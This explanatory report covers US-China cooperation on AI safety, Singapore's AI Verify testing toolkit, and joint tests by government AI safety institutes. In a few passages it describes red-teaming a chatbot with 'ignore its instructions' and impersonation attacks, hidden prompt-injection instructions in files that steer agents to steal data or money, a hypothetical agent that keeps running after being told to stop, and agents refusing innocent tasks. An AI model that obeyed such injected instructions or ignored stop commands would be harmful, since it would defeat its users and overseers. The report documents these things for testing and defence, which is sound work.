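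However, much of this sharing rests on international rules. Under an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed the aircraft may take part. American investigators therefore joined the Indonesian and Ethiopian inquiries into the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. No treaty gives foreign investigators a similar role after an AI accident.

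The same aircraft also shows that a company can take part in safety sharing for decades and still hide an awkward fact. Boeing, hurrying to compete with the Airbus A320neo, left a new flight-control system out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 it admitted that two employees had deceived the American regulator about that system.

AI differs from aviation in other ways too. A plane crash is hard to hide, while an AI failure may leave traces only in a company's own logs. Boeing and Airbus also come from allied countries. Knowing how to prevent a crash seldom helps anyone build a weapon, but a test of whether a model can break into computers measures an ability that armies want.

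During the Cold War, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) says this was possible because both sides clearly benefited and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

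### What makes some research riskier to share

Bucknall and colleagues wrote the main analysis behind the Singapore argument. They identify four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could backfire:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leader.
- It could expose secrets about other technologies. For example, researchers who want to estimate the damage AI could do to a power grid need to know the grid's weak points.
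- It could give a hostile partner an opening, such as the chance to hide a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

They then judge four areas of research against these risks: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means methods of checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, and infrastructure covers shared tools and computing power.

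| Area | Makes AI more capable | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

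Protocols are the most suitable area for rivals to share because they consist mostly of what everyone already knows, though governments and companies sometimes push standards that favour their own products. Verification is almost as suitable because it confirms a claim that someone has already made and need not uncover anything new. Infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster bought for safety research can also train a dangerous model, although sharing the cluster makes such misuse easier to notice.

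Evaluations are risky to share mainly because testers look for techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and those techniques can also improve a product. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their systems.

These ratings are the writers' judgements, and nobody has measured the risks. None of the 22 writers lists a Chinese employer, so officials in Beijing might rate the same areas differently. The analysis also isn't independent support for the Singapore Consensus, because Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both.

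The Consensus also claims somewhat more than its source does. It cites Bucknall and colleagues when it lists verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as promising areas for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues agree about the first two, but they consider evaluations a harder area, though not one to avoid. They do not rate methods of training a model to behave well, which make up much of the Consensus's section on development, so the case for sharing those methods remains largely unexamined.

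### A shared format for incident reports

Suppose an AI agent at a freight company in Shenzhen cancels 4,000 bookings by mistake and keeps running for six minutes after it is told to stop. A shared format for incident reports might include the type of system, what it did, which safeguard failed, how much damage followed and whether a fix exists. An engineer in Seattle who runs a similar agent could then check whether hers also fails to stop on command.

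The blank report format carries almost no risk, because it contains no technical secrets and gives nobody access to a model. A completed report can be more sensitive because it may describe a weakness the developer has not yet fixed, and a long series of reports would show how widely a company uses its agents. The two sides could agree on the format first, then exchange details of a weakness only after the developer has fixed it.

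Bucknall and colleagues note that existing incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep quiet. They suggest that countries first agree on what counts as an AI incident, then on how serious an incident must be to be reported and who should receive the report. Governments also need that definition for the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment manager Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

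Lawrence Wong's proposed pilot scheme would need such a format too, but no format can make companies fill it in honestly.

### A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge

Testers can ask a model to solve problems that someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen would face, then compare its answers with those of trained biologists. If American and Chinese testers shared the whole test, the questions and correct answers would show each side what the other's specialists know and which steps they think are hardest. Anyone trying to build a model with these abilities could also use the test to measure progress.

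Sharing only the test's design would be safer. The two sides could agree on how many questions to ask, how biologists should grade the answers, whether to switch off the model's safeguards first, and what score should lead to further checks. Each side would then write its own questions and keep them secret. If a developer in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco both reported that a model had passed the agreed threshold, each would know roughly what the other meant, but they could not be sure that the two sets of questions were equally hard.

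Bucknall and colleagues mention another possibility, a secure computing environment that keeps the test data private. Early trials suggest this can work, but both sides would have to trust whoever built the environment.

Chinese testers have more to gain from joint tests than American testers do. American testers can already download a Chinese open-weight model and run any secret test on it, and the US government's testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. Chinese testers cannot do this with a closed American model. Washington may see the unequal benefit as a reason to refuse.

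### Checking that a developer keeps a commitment

If a developer promises not to train any model above a certain size until outsiders have reviewed its safety plan, an inspector needs to know how much computing power the developer has used, but not how the model works. Chips might record their own use in a way the owner cannot alter, or inspectors might spot-check chip shipments. The developer might also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

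Research on verification methods adds little to what AI can do, and the parties can limit a check to facts they have agreed to disclose. Bucknall and colleagues compare such limits to those in the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly over each other's territory but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

The risk of exposure is larger with verification, because inspectors in a data centre may learn about its hardware and security. A hostile partner might also build a backdoor into a verification tool so that it can fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This might not satisfy Beijing if the tool sits inside an American chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips. Methods that do not depend on a particular chip design would avoid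 some of that suspicion, but they are at an early stage.

Washington and Beijing have not agreed to any limits on training frontier models, so inspectors would have nothing to check. For now, researchers can only develop inspection methods.

### Better products, revealed abilities and doubtful motives

One objection to sharing safety methods is that they often improve products as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This made models better behaved, but also much more useful to paying customers, so an American official could reasonably hesitate to give a Chinese company the next such method. Supporters can reply that rivals should concentrate on reporting formats, standards and verification. That reply is sound, but it would exclude much of the Singapore agenda. For academic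 work, a better reply is that researchers already publish many such methods, so a meeting in Singapore would reveal little that a rival could not read anyway.

Test results can also reveal what a model can do. American developers already publish many results on dangerous abilities when they release a model, so sharing those reveals nothing new. But other developers would learn most from unpublished failures, such as an attack that got past every safeguard, and the objection to sharing applies to these until the developer has fixed the flaw.

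Each side may also doubt that the other is sincere. Li points out that Chinese research bodies work close to the state, so Western researchers have to ask whether a co-author's views are independent. Chinese researchers have grounds for doubt too, since the American vice-president, JD Vance, declared in 2025 that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk it tracked except privacy. It left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people, which makes diplomatic posturing a less likely explanation for the overlap. But the study used documents collected in April 2024. Donald Trump has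 since revoked one of its main American texts, the Biden administration's order on AI safety, so the overlap may be smaller now.

An expert writing for Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, reports that many American and Chinese experts share similar concerns about the future of AI despite their political differences. The centre takes part in dialogues between the two sides, so it is not a disinterested source. Rivals can share some kinds of work without trusting each other. An American engineer, for example, can inspect and run Chinese testing software without knowing why its developers released it. Incident reports do require trust, because the reader usually cannot check them.

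### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models at an "industrial scale", which means training their own models on the American models' answers. They said this had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). dpa-AFX's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) names the six companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that the companies used networks of fraudulent accounts, sent queries in bulk and tricked models into revealing their hidden reasoning.

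China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The two governments are partly arguing about different things. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that the technique is neither new nor illegal, and that the dispute is over large-scale use of another company's model without permission. Anthropic says it has disrupted further campaigns of this kind by seven laboratories in China since February.

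The accusation makes sharing harder, especially for evaluations. A safety tester sends a model thousands of questions and stores the answers, which may look much like distillation to the developer. The agencies advised American companies to tighten identity checks and move suspected copiers to weaker models, while admitting that this could affect legitimate users. A researcher in Shanghai testing an American model for safety might be given a weaker one without knowing it, and her results would be wrong. Companies also have more reason to hide a model's reasoning, which safety researchers want to read for signs of deception.

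The dispute matters less for incident formats and verification, because neither requires access to a rival's model. Neither side can easily prove its case in public today, but verification research might help settle the dispute. Bucknall and colleagues mention methods of checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular set of data. If such methods matured, a Chinese company could in principle show what it had trained on without publishing the data.

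Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) warned that the accusation could complicate relations before the Trump–Xi meeting later that month, but the two leaders still agreed there on an AI dialogue. Contact between companies may be slower to recover. Alibaba had a contributor at the Singapore meeting in May, four months before the American agencies named it. An American developer's lawyers might now question why its engineers should meet with Alibaba's.

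### How much Americans and Chinese write together

Co-authorship is one measure of whether researchers cooperate in practice, but there appears to be no published count of joint American and Chinese AI safety papers for 2025 or 2026. The best figures come from Bucknall and colleagues, whose data run to 2022. They found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and stayed ahead, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

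More recent counts cover neighbouring fields or AI as a whole. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, counted 13 papers co-written by American and Chinese authors and 29 by Americans and Britons. About 3% of the 389 papers with an American author had a Chinese co-author.

*An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, by Knight for the magazine WIRED, found a similar share at one of the largest AI conferences. American and Chinese laboratories collaborated on 141 of the papers, or 2.7%, compared with 134 of 4,497, or 3.0%, in 2024. The number of joint papers rose, but more slowly than the total.

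Studies covering longer periods show a decline in collaboration. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications and concluded that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, then gave way to what they call "strategic bifurcation". The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* dates the turn in technology research generally to 2019. Kan and Meghjani report in *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows* that the United States is still China's largest single partner, but that only a quarter of China's international collaborations now involve Americans, down from more than half ten years earlier. China's growing output does not explain the fall, which is steeper after the institute adjusts for that growth.

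In his essay, Li argues that cooperation on AI governance research has instead intensified under the second Trump administration. His evidence is mostly meetings, including twelve rounds of talks since 2019 between experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, who also published a joint glossary of AI terms and updated it in January 2026. He also cites the first Singapore Consensus. Both trends could be real, since a few well-connected people can meet more often while thousands of ordinary researchers write fewer papers together.

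The glossary is also an example of the low-risk sharing that Bucknall and colleagues favour, because it records how each side uses a term and reveals nothing about anyone's models. Counts of joint papers would leave out most work of this kind. For example, Chinese and American engineers might agree on an incident format in Singapore and never publish a paper about it.

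## AI Verify and the attempt at a common way of testing

A common testing procedure is among the safest things for rivals to share, because they can agree on how to test models without giving each other access to them. Singapore began work on such a procedure three years before it first convened AI safety scientists. It released AI Verify in 2022 so that companies could show customers how well they managed their AI systems. It has since added a toolkit for language models and proposed an international standard.

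### From written guidance to testing tools

Singapore has no general law on AI, and Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* calls the government's approach light-touch. That approach started with the Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies published in 2019, with a second edition in 2020. Companies that follow the guide decide who is responsible for an AI system, how much people should be involved in its decisions, how to manage its data and what to tell customers. The government published a version for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. Singapore also chairs the ASEAN working group behind a similar regional guide, according to IMDA officials in *Strengthening global AI Safety*.

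Guidance alone doesn't let a customer check whether a company follows it. In May 2022 IMDA and Singapore's privacy regulator released a pilot version of AI Verify, which companies could run on their own systems. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) states that AI Verify does not define ethical standards and that a system tested with it may still be biased or unsafe. Ten organisations had tried it or commented on it before the launch, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but none was Chinese.

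In June 2023 IMDA published the code for anyone to use and change, and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it further. The original toolkit suits traditional AI, such as a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay. A chatbot is harder to test because it can answer the same question in many different ways, so in May 2024 the Foundation launched Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for applications that use large language models. According to its *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the Foundation extended the AI Verify checklist to generative AI a year later.

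### Testing a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank wants to test a chatbot that answers employees' questions about lending rules by looking them up in the bank's policy documents. The bank first works through a checklist under eleven principles, including transparency, safety, fairness and human oversight. Under each principle the AI Verify Foundation lists outcomes to aim for, processes for reaching them and the evidence that the bank should keep. Some of the checks, adapted to the chatbot, look like this:

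| Principle | Process | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Label the chatbot so that employees know they are dealing with AI | The label, with a notice that answers can be wrong |
| Transparency | Plan how to tell users about an incident | The communication plan |
| Explainability | If the chosen model is hard to explain, write down why the bank chose it | Reasons, risk assessment and trade-offs |
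| Reproducibility | Ask the same question several times and check that the answers stay within limits the bank has set | A record of the results |
| Reproducibility | Log every question and answer | The logs, including whether a person accepted or rejected the answer |

The bank marks each check as done, not done or not applicable, and can explain its answer. The current version has 106 checks, ranging from one on explainability to 17 on safety.

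Technical tests come next. The original toolkit tests only fairness, explainability and robustness, so for the other eight principles a company relies on the checklist. For its chatbot, the bank would use Moonshot together with the Starter Kit, IMDA's voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the five risks that the kit covers:

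- hallucination and inaccuracy
- bias in decision making
- undesirable content
- data leakage
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, meaning inputs that someone has written to trick the model

This bank would probably concentrate on wrong answers, leaks and attempts to trick the chatbot. Bias would matter more if employees also used the chatbot to judge loan applications.

Moonshot supports two kinds of test. In a benchmark, the tester asks the chatbot a fixed set of questions and marks the answers. The bank might ask how large a loan a branch manager can approve alone, a limit stated in its documents. In red teaming, people attack the chatbot, for example by pretending to be a manager who urgently needs to know a colleague's salary or by telling it to ignore its instructions.

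One simple measure is the hallucination rate, the share of answers that the documents do not support. If *n* is the number of questions and *w* the number of unsupported answers, the rate *h* and its approximate 95% confidence interval are:

*h* = *w* / *n*

interval = *h* ± 1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*) / *n*)

In an invented example, the chatbot answers 400 questions and gives 18 unsupported answers, so *h* is 4.5% and the interval runs from about 2.5% to 6.5%. If the bank decided beforehand to accept at most 5%, the chatbot seems to pass, but the true rate could easily be above the limit. At the same rate, the bank would need about 6,600 questions to bring the top of the interval down to 5%. The bank might do better to read the 18 failures. If a dozen come from one outdated document, replacing it will help more than further testing.

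The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It can't correct for questions that differ from what employees ask, or for a marker who misjudges the answers.

### What the report shows and does not certify

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is an example of a finished report, for a made-up company with a traditional model that predicts loan defaults. Of the 85 items on the checklist, the company had carried out 32, had not carried out 29 and considered 24 not applicable, and it still received a full report. For each gap, the toolkit prints a standard explanation of the risk and a recommendation, usually to consider carrying out the missing item.

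The test results come with similar wording. The sample model was right 50% of the time on ordinary data and 26% of the time after the toolkit slightly altered the data, and the verdict is that it "may not be robust". The explanation covers the drop but not the original 50%, which a coin toss would match. In the fairness test, the model's error rates differed between the two gender groups by at most 4 percentage points, and the company decides whether that is acceptable.

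An AI Verify report is therefore mostly a company's own answers about its system, with a few test results, rather than a certificate, and it has no pass mark. A "yes" on the checklist means the company claims to have the evidence, and no outsider has to look at it. The results also apply only to the version the company tested, so a bank that swaps the model behind its chatbot would have to test again.

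### The assurance pilot of 2025

The Foundation and IMDA tried to bring in outside testers in February 2025 with the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which they announced at the Paris AI summit. They matched 17 organisations that used generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025) lists an airport's virtual assistant, a summariser of medical reports and a bank's internal chatbot among the applications.

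The AI Verify Foundation set five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one large language model or a model that also handles images or sound.
- It had to be in use or about to go into use.
- The testers had to run technical tests and not just review paperwork.
- They had to test the whole application as well as the model inside it.
- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or used the application.

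Testing took place in March and April 2025. Twelve of the applications served the organisations' own staff, five served outsiders, and most had a person checking the output. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, fifteen summarised text and thirteen searched a collection of documents before answering, as the imaginary lending chatbot does.

The testers rarely used ready-made sets of questions, except to check whether applications for the public would produce offensive or harmful content. Most wrote questions for the particular application, and many added simulated conversations or deliberate attacks. A hospital, for example, would learn little from a general exam about whether its summariser leaves out a patient's allergy. This complicates the idea of a common test, because two banks could follow the same procedure but could hardly use the same questions.

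The AI Verify Foundation also advised testers to look at the steps inside an application. If the lending chatbot gives a wrong answer, the model may have misread the right document or the search may have fetched an old one, and testers can't tell which from the answer alone.

Marking the answers was also a problem. Human experts are slow and expensive, so testers often use a second language model instead. The Foundation considers this necessary at scale but wants people to check the second model's judgement, for instance by marking a sample themselves. The second model may have the same blind spots as the one it is marking.

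These lessons come from a two-month pilot with 17 volunteers, and the organisers wrote them up. The pilot did not compare tested applications with untested ones, so it can't show that testing prevented any harm. It was more useful as a survey of what testers do, because there was no agreed good practice. Participants asked for industry standards and a way to accredit testers, and Singapore has since worked on both.

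In July 2025 the Foundation turned the pilot into a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continues to match companies with testers. Regulators can observe, but a company may keep them out. Regulators who attend do not promise that a tested application will satisfy their rules.

### Matching American and international standards

Suppose developers in Shenzhen and Seattle both offer a chatbot to a hospital group in Jakarta, and each reports that its product leaks patient data in 2% of tests. The hospital group would learn little from comparing these figures if one developer tested with polite questions and the other hired attackers. A common method for choosing questions, marking answers and reporting uncertainty would make the results comparable.

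Singapore has tried to fit AI Verify to rules that companies already follow. In October 2023, IMDA and the American standards agency, NIST, published a joint mapping between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) does the same for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages its AI. For example, the ISO clauses on staff responsibilities and on reporting concerns correspond to AI Verify's checks on accountability. A bank that has documented who is responsible for its chatbot can use the same document for ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify.

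A mapping like this only saves paperwork, because it matches headings and doesn't require NIST or an ISO auditor to accept an AI Verify report as evidence. Singapore completed the American mapping long before its joint mapping of AI frameworks with China.

International standards committees are a more natural place for the United States and China to meet. SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, first met in Beijing in 2018, and an American organisation runs its secretariat. It held its 17th plenary in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026, the first in Southeast Asia. The organisers, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, expected more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies, including those of both countries (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026).

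Singapore proposed a standard there, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI systems. It builds on the AI Verify toolkit, the Starter Kit and the Sandbox, and its stated purpose is to make results reproducible and comparable. This fits the pilot's finding, because the proposal would standardise how testers work but let them write their own questions. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reports that officials at the plenary also said adoption of such standards would depend on credible certification and inclusive participation.

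ISO's voting rules help explain why this route appeals to a small state. Each participating country has one vote, so Singapore's counts as much as America's or China's. A draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so neither the United States nor China can block it alone. But the organisers issued their announcement on the opening day, so it does not show that the American or Chinese delegation liked the proposal.

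The proposal is at most the first standard of its kind from ISO and IEC, though its organisers called it the first international one. In 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-profit, presented generative AI standards in Geneva that it also called the first in the world. According to the South China Morning Post, people from Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent had worked on them with people from OpenAI and Nvidia, so American and Chinese companies could evidently write standards together without Singapore.

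China also has its own AI standards committee. Its 41 members include executives from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and its remit covers assessment and testing, the South China Morning Post reported. If Chinese companies test to their own national standards and American companies follow NIST, buyers elsewhere will have to work out how the results compare. An ISO standard would help only if companies from both countries used it.

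### Chinese companies as members, toolmakers and users

Chinese companies have taken part in the Foundation from the beginning. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) lists SenseTime and Meta among more than 50 founding general members. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, has been on the US trade blacklist since 2019. Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and RealAI have since joined, as have OpenAI and the Beijing-based Concordia AI, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*.

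The Foundation credits two Chinese research bodies, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Alibaba's Damo Academy, among the design partners and contributors for its Moonshot tool. The United States added the Beijing academy to its trade blacklist in March 2025. MLCommons, a US-based benchmarking group which also contributed to Moonshot, has worked with the Foundation and the National University of Singapore on a Chinese-language version of its safety test, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World Gen AI Systems*.

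There is much less evidence that Chinese companies use the tools. Singapore Airlines describes itself as an early user of AI Verify, and the Singapore start-up Finbots.AI says it completed the toolkit, but Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and SenseTime mention only shared aims and principles in their statements. Chinese open-weight models can be tested without their developers' involvement, because anyone can run Moonshot on them. The pilot's summary of results does not identify the models used in the 17 applications.

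The AI Verify Foundation aims to be a "neutral platform" for work on testing, but seven of its nine premier members are American companies: Amazon's cloud business, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. The other two are IMDA and Resaro, a Singapore testing firm. Two-thirds of the premier members' representatives can amend the Foundation's published charter. If each member appoints the same number, the American companies could do so without anyone else. They are unlikely to do so against the government's wishes, because IMDA owns the Foundation. Still, a Chinese company that wanted an equal say over the tools would notice that American companies hold most of the senior seats.

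### How much a voluntary test is worth

The most obvious criticism of AI Verify is that it is voluntary. A company whose chatbot leaks data can skip the test, or run it and keep the result to itself, so the published cases come from organisations that expected to look reasonably good. The Ministry of Communications and Information chose in 2022 to let companies test themselves, partly to protect their commercial interests, and Chinese and American developers can now use the tools without submitting to a foreign regulator. Singapore could make testing compulsory for companies that operate there, but having to report to a government agency would give developers from both countries a reason to stay away, which would weaken Singapore's position as a convener.

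Self-testing is a weaker point that the Foundation has partly addressed. Outside testers did the testing in the pilot, and the accreditation programme that Teo announced at the 2026 ISE adds a check on those testers. The Foundation assesses a testing firm's technical skill, finances, standing and readiness, and accreditation lasts 12 months. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported that the scheme would start by the third quarter of the year.

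An accredited tester can still miss things. The Foundation's assessment leaves out how a system changes after the test, differences in how customers deploy it and risks from connecting it to other companies' systems. Yet the pilot was set up because connecting models to an organisation's existing data and systems creates new ways to fail. Accreditation helps a bank find a firm that knows how to test in a new market full of unfamiliar names, but the bank must still decide what to test and when to repeat it.

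AI Verify also has little to do with the gravest risks on the Singapore Consensus's agenda. A tester who shows that a bank's chatbot rarely invents lending rules learns nothing about whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when observed. The AI Verify Foundation itself focuses on reliable applications, and describes work on model safety as necessary but not sufficient for them. Some methods apply to both kinds of testing, such as confidence intervals, deliberate attacks and checks on automated marking, but wide adoption of a common method for testing applications wouldn't necessarily make frontier models safer.

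AI Verify's narrow scope makes cooperation easier. A failed test of a lending chatbot reveals no weapons knowledge and few trade secrets, so engineers from Alibaba and Google can discuss it with less worry about export controls. Singapore has been able to bring both countries' companies into the AI Verify Foundation partly because it has asked them to work on problems that neither government guards closely. Their cooperation on chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they would share results on dangerous abilities.

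Members' commercial interests deserve more suspicion. Many members sell testing or compliance services, and their statements on the Foundation's website often read like advertisements. Protum, for example, says its certification services make AI Verify's principles "commercially actionable". IMDA and the Foundation charge nothing for introductions in the Sandbox, but testers may use these introductions to win paying customers. The two organizations are also working toward paying part of the testers' fees, and eligibility will depend partly on whether the testing takes place in Singapore.

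Independent testing needs firms that can earn a living from it, and a government that earns money from trust has a reason to protect its reputation, so these commercial interests don't make the tests bad. The conflict of interest is greater in accreditation, because Resaro holds a premier seat in the Foundation and is also among the firms that expressed interest in the Foundation's accreditation. If the Foundation published its full assessment criteria and had non-members decide on applications, a buyer in Shanghai or San Francisco would have less reason to wonder whether membership helps.

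## Singapore's safety institute and its joint tests with other governments

AI Verify is for companies that want to test a particular application. The Singapore AI Safety Institute handles most questions about how AI agents behave in general, and it does much of its testing with other governments' institutes. China does not belong to their network, although its developers make some of the world's strongest models.

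### An institute inside a university

Singapore's safety institute is housed in the Digital Trust Centre at NTU. Josephine Teo announced the centre in June 2022, two years before it took on AI safety, and its first subjects included trusted data sharing and digital identity, according to EDB's *NTU to set up 50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. IMDA and the National Research Foundation have funded the centre since October 2022. Their S$50 million also covers its other work, including training 100 researchers and helping companies develop products, so only part of it pays for AI safety. By comparison, Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became its AI safety institute.

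The Singapore institute does not appear to publish how many staff it has. Four of its people and four Koreans wrote its most detailed report on AI agents, which suggests the institute's team is small.

Singapore AISI began with four broad themes: testing, safe model design, content assurance and governance. It now describes its main work as testing models in different languages and cultures, testing agents, and studying effects on people, such as emotional dependency on chatbots. Its description does not mention tests for dangerous biological knowledge or hacking ability, which are a large part of the British institute's work. Like AI Verify, the institute has mostly chosen subjects that governments do not guard closely.

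Singapore's other public funding is harder to classify as safety spending. The government plans to spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research through 2030, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). Responsible AI is one priority, but the money also covers resource-efficient systems, training for students and academics, and help for industries that adopt AI. A separate S$50 million centre for online safety, launched in 2024, works on problems such as deepfakes.

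The Singapore AI Safety Hub is a private non-profit that hosts events and gives people in the field a place to meet. It helped run the workshop on the first Singapore Consensus, so the government can draw on a local community it does not employ.

### Ten members, without China

The network of institutes began with a statement at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco that November, according to its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Singapore joined a group whose membership others had largely decided. Italy and Germany had also signed the Seoul statement, but American cabinet members announced in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last place for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety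 Institute International Network*.

ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* described China as "conspicuously absent" from the network. This may simply have been because China had not named a national institute, although several government-linked bodies did similar work. But the network also accepts "government mandated offices", so the lack of an institute did not necessarily keep China out.

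In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, as the United States had already done with its own institute. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The same ten members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance for independent testers. It covers how to choose a benchmark, how to get a model's best performance and what to record, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote an accompanying paper on testing whole AI systems instead of just the models inside them.

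China responded with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Universities, laboratories and think tanks announced it at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network, and it is closer to a coalition than to a government laboratory with its own testers. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as China's bid to be included in international discussions of AI safety.

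The bid has not succeeded so far, and neither side appears to have announced a joint test or a formal link. The two sides do have personal contacts through the second Singapore meeting. Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, which are among the institutions behind CnAISDA, all had people there, and officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes also contributed.

### How three teams scored the same model differently

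In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test, on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted to compare their testing methods, so they used public benchmarks, including two they knew were probably too easy for the model.

On one benchmark of school mathematics problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet the model scored 89.9% in the Singaporean team's test, against 94.8% in the British team's and 96.4% in the American team's. After the teams shared their code and logs, they traced the gap to how their programs picked the answer out of the model's text and how long they let the model reason. For example, if a program looks for "18" and the model writes "eighteen dollars", a right answer can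 count as wrong. Singapore's corrected score for the same model was 96.2%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

The other difference was deliberate. The teams wrote different prompts for a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The test is scored by F1, which combines how many of the model's answers are right with how much of the correct answer it finds. The Americans gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's prompt, which gave basic instructions and four examples, and 73.3 with Britain's, which gave basic instructions and no examples. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only with the American prompt.

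The teams discussed registering their methods before testing and agreeing on how to report negative results. Both practices are common in medical trials, and rivals could adopt them without sharing models or secret test questions.

### Testing agents in 2025

A multilingual exercise followed in February 2025. Later that year nine members, all but the United States, jointly tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the two strands, one led by Singapore and the other by Britain.

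Singapore's strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks per language. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In the rest, nobody was malicious, but a careless agent could still do harm, for example by posting a prepared message that contained a password.

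The larger, closed-weight agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23%. The failure rates overstate how often the agents were unsafe, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or being unable to finish it. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

Two other models acted as judges, and people checked their work. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the judges disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average and were usually more lenient. In one task, the user asked to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classed the request as harmless.
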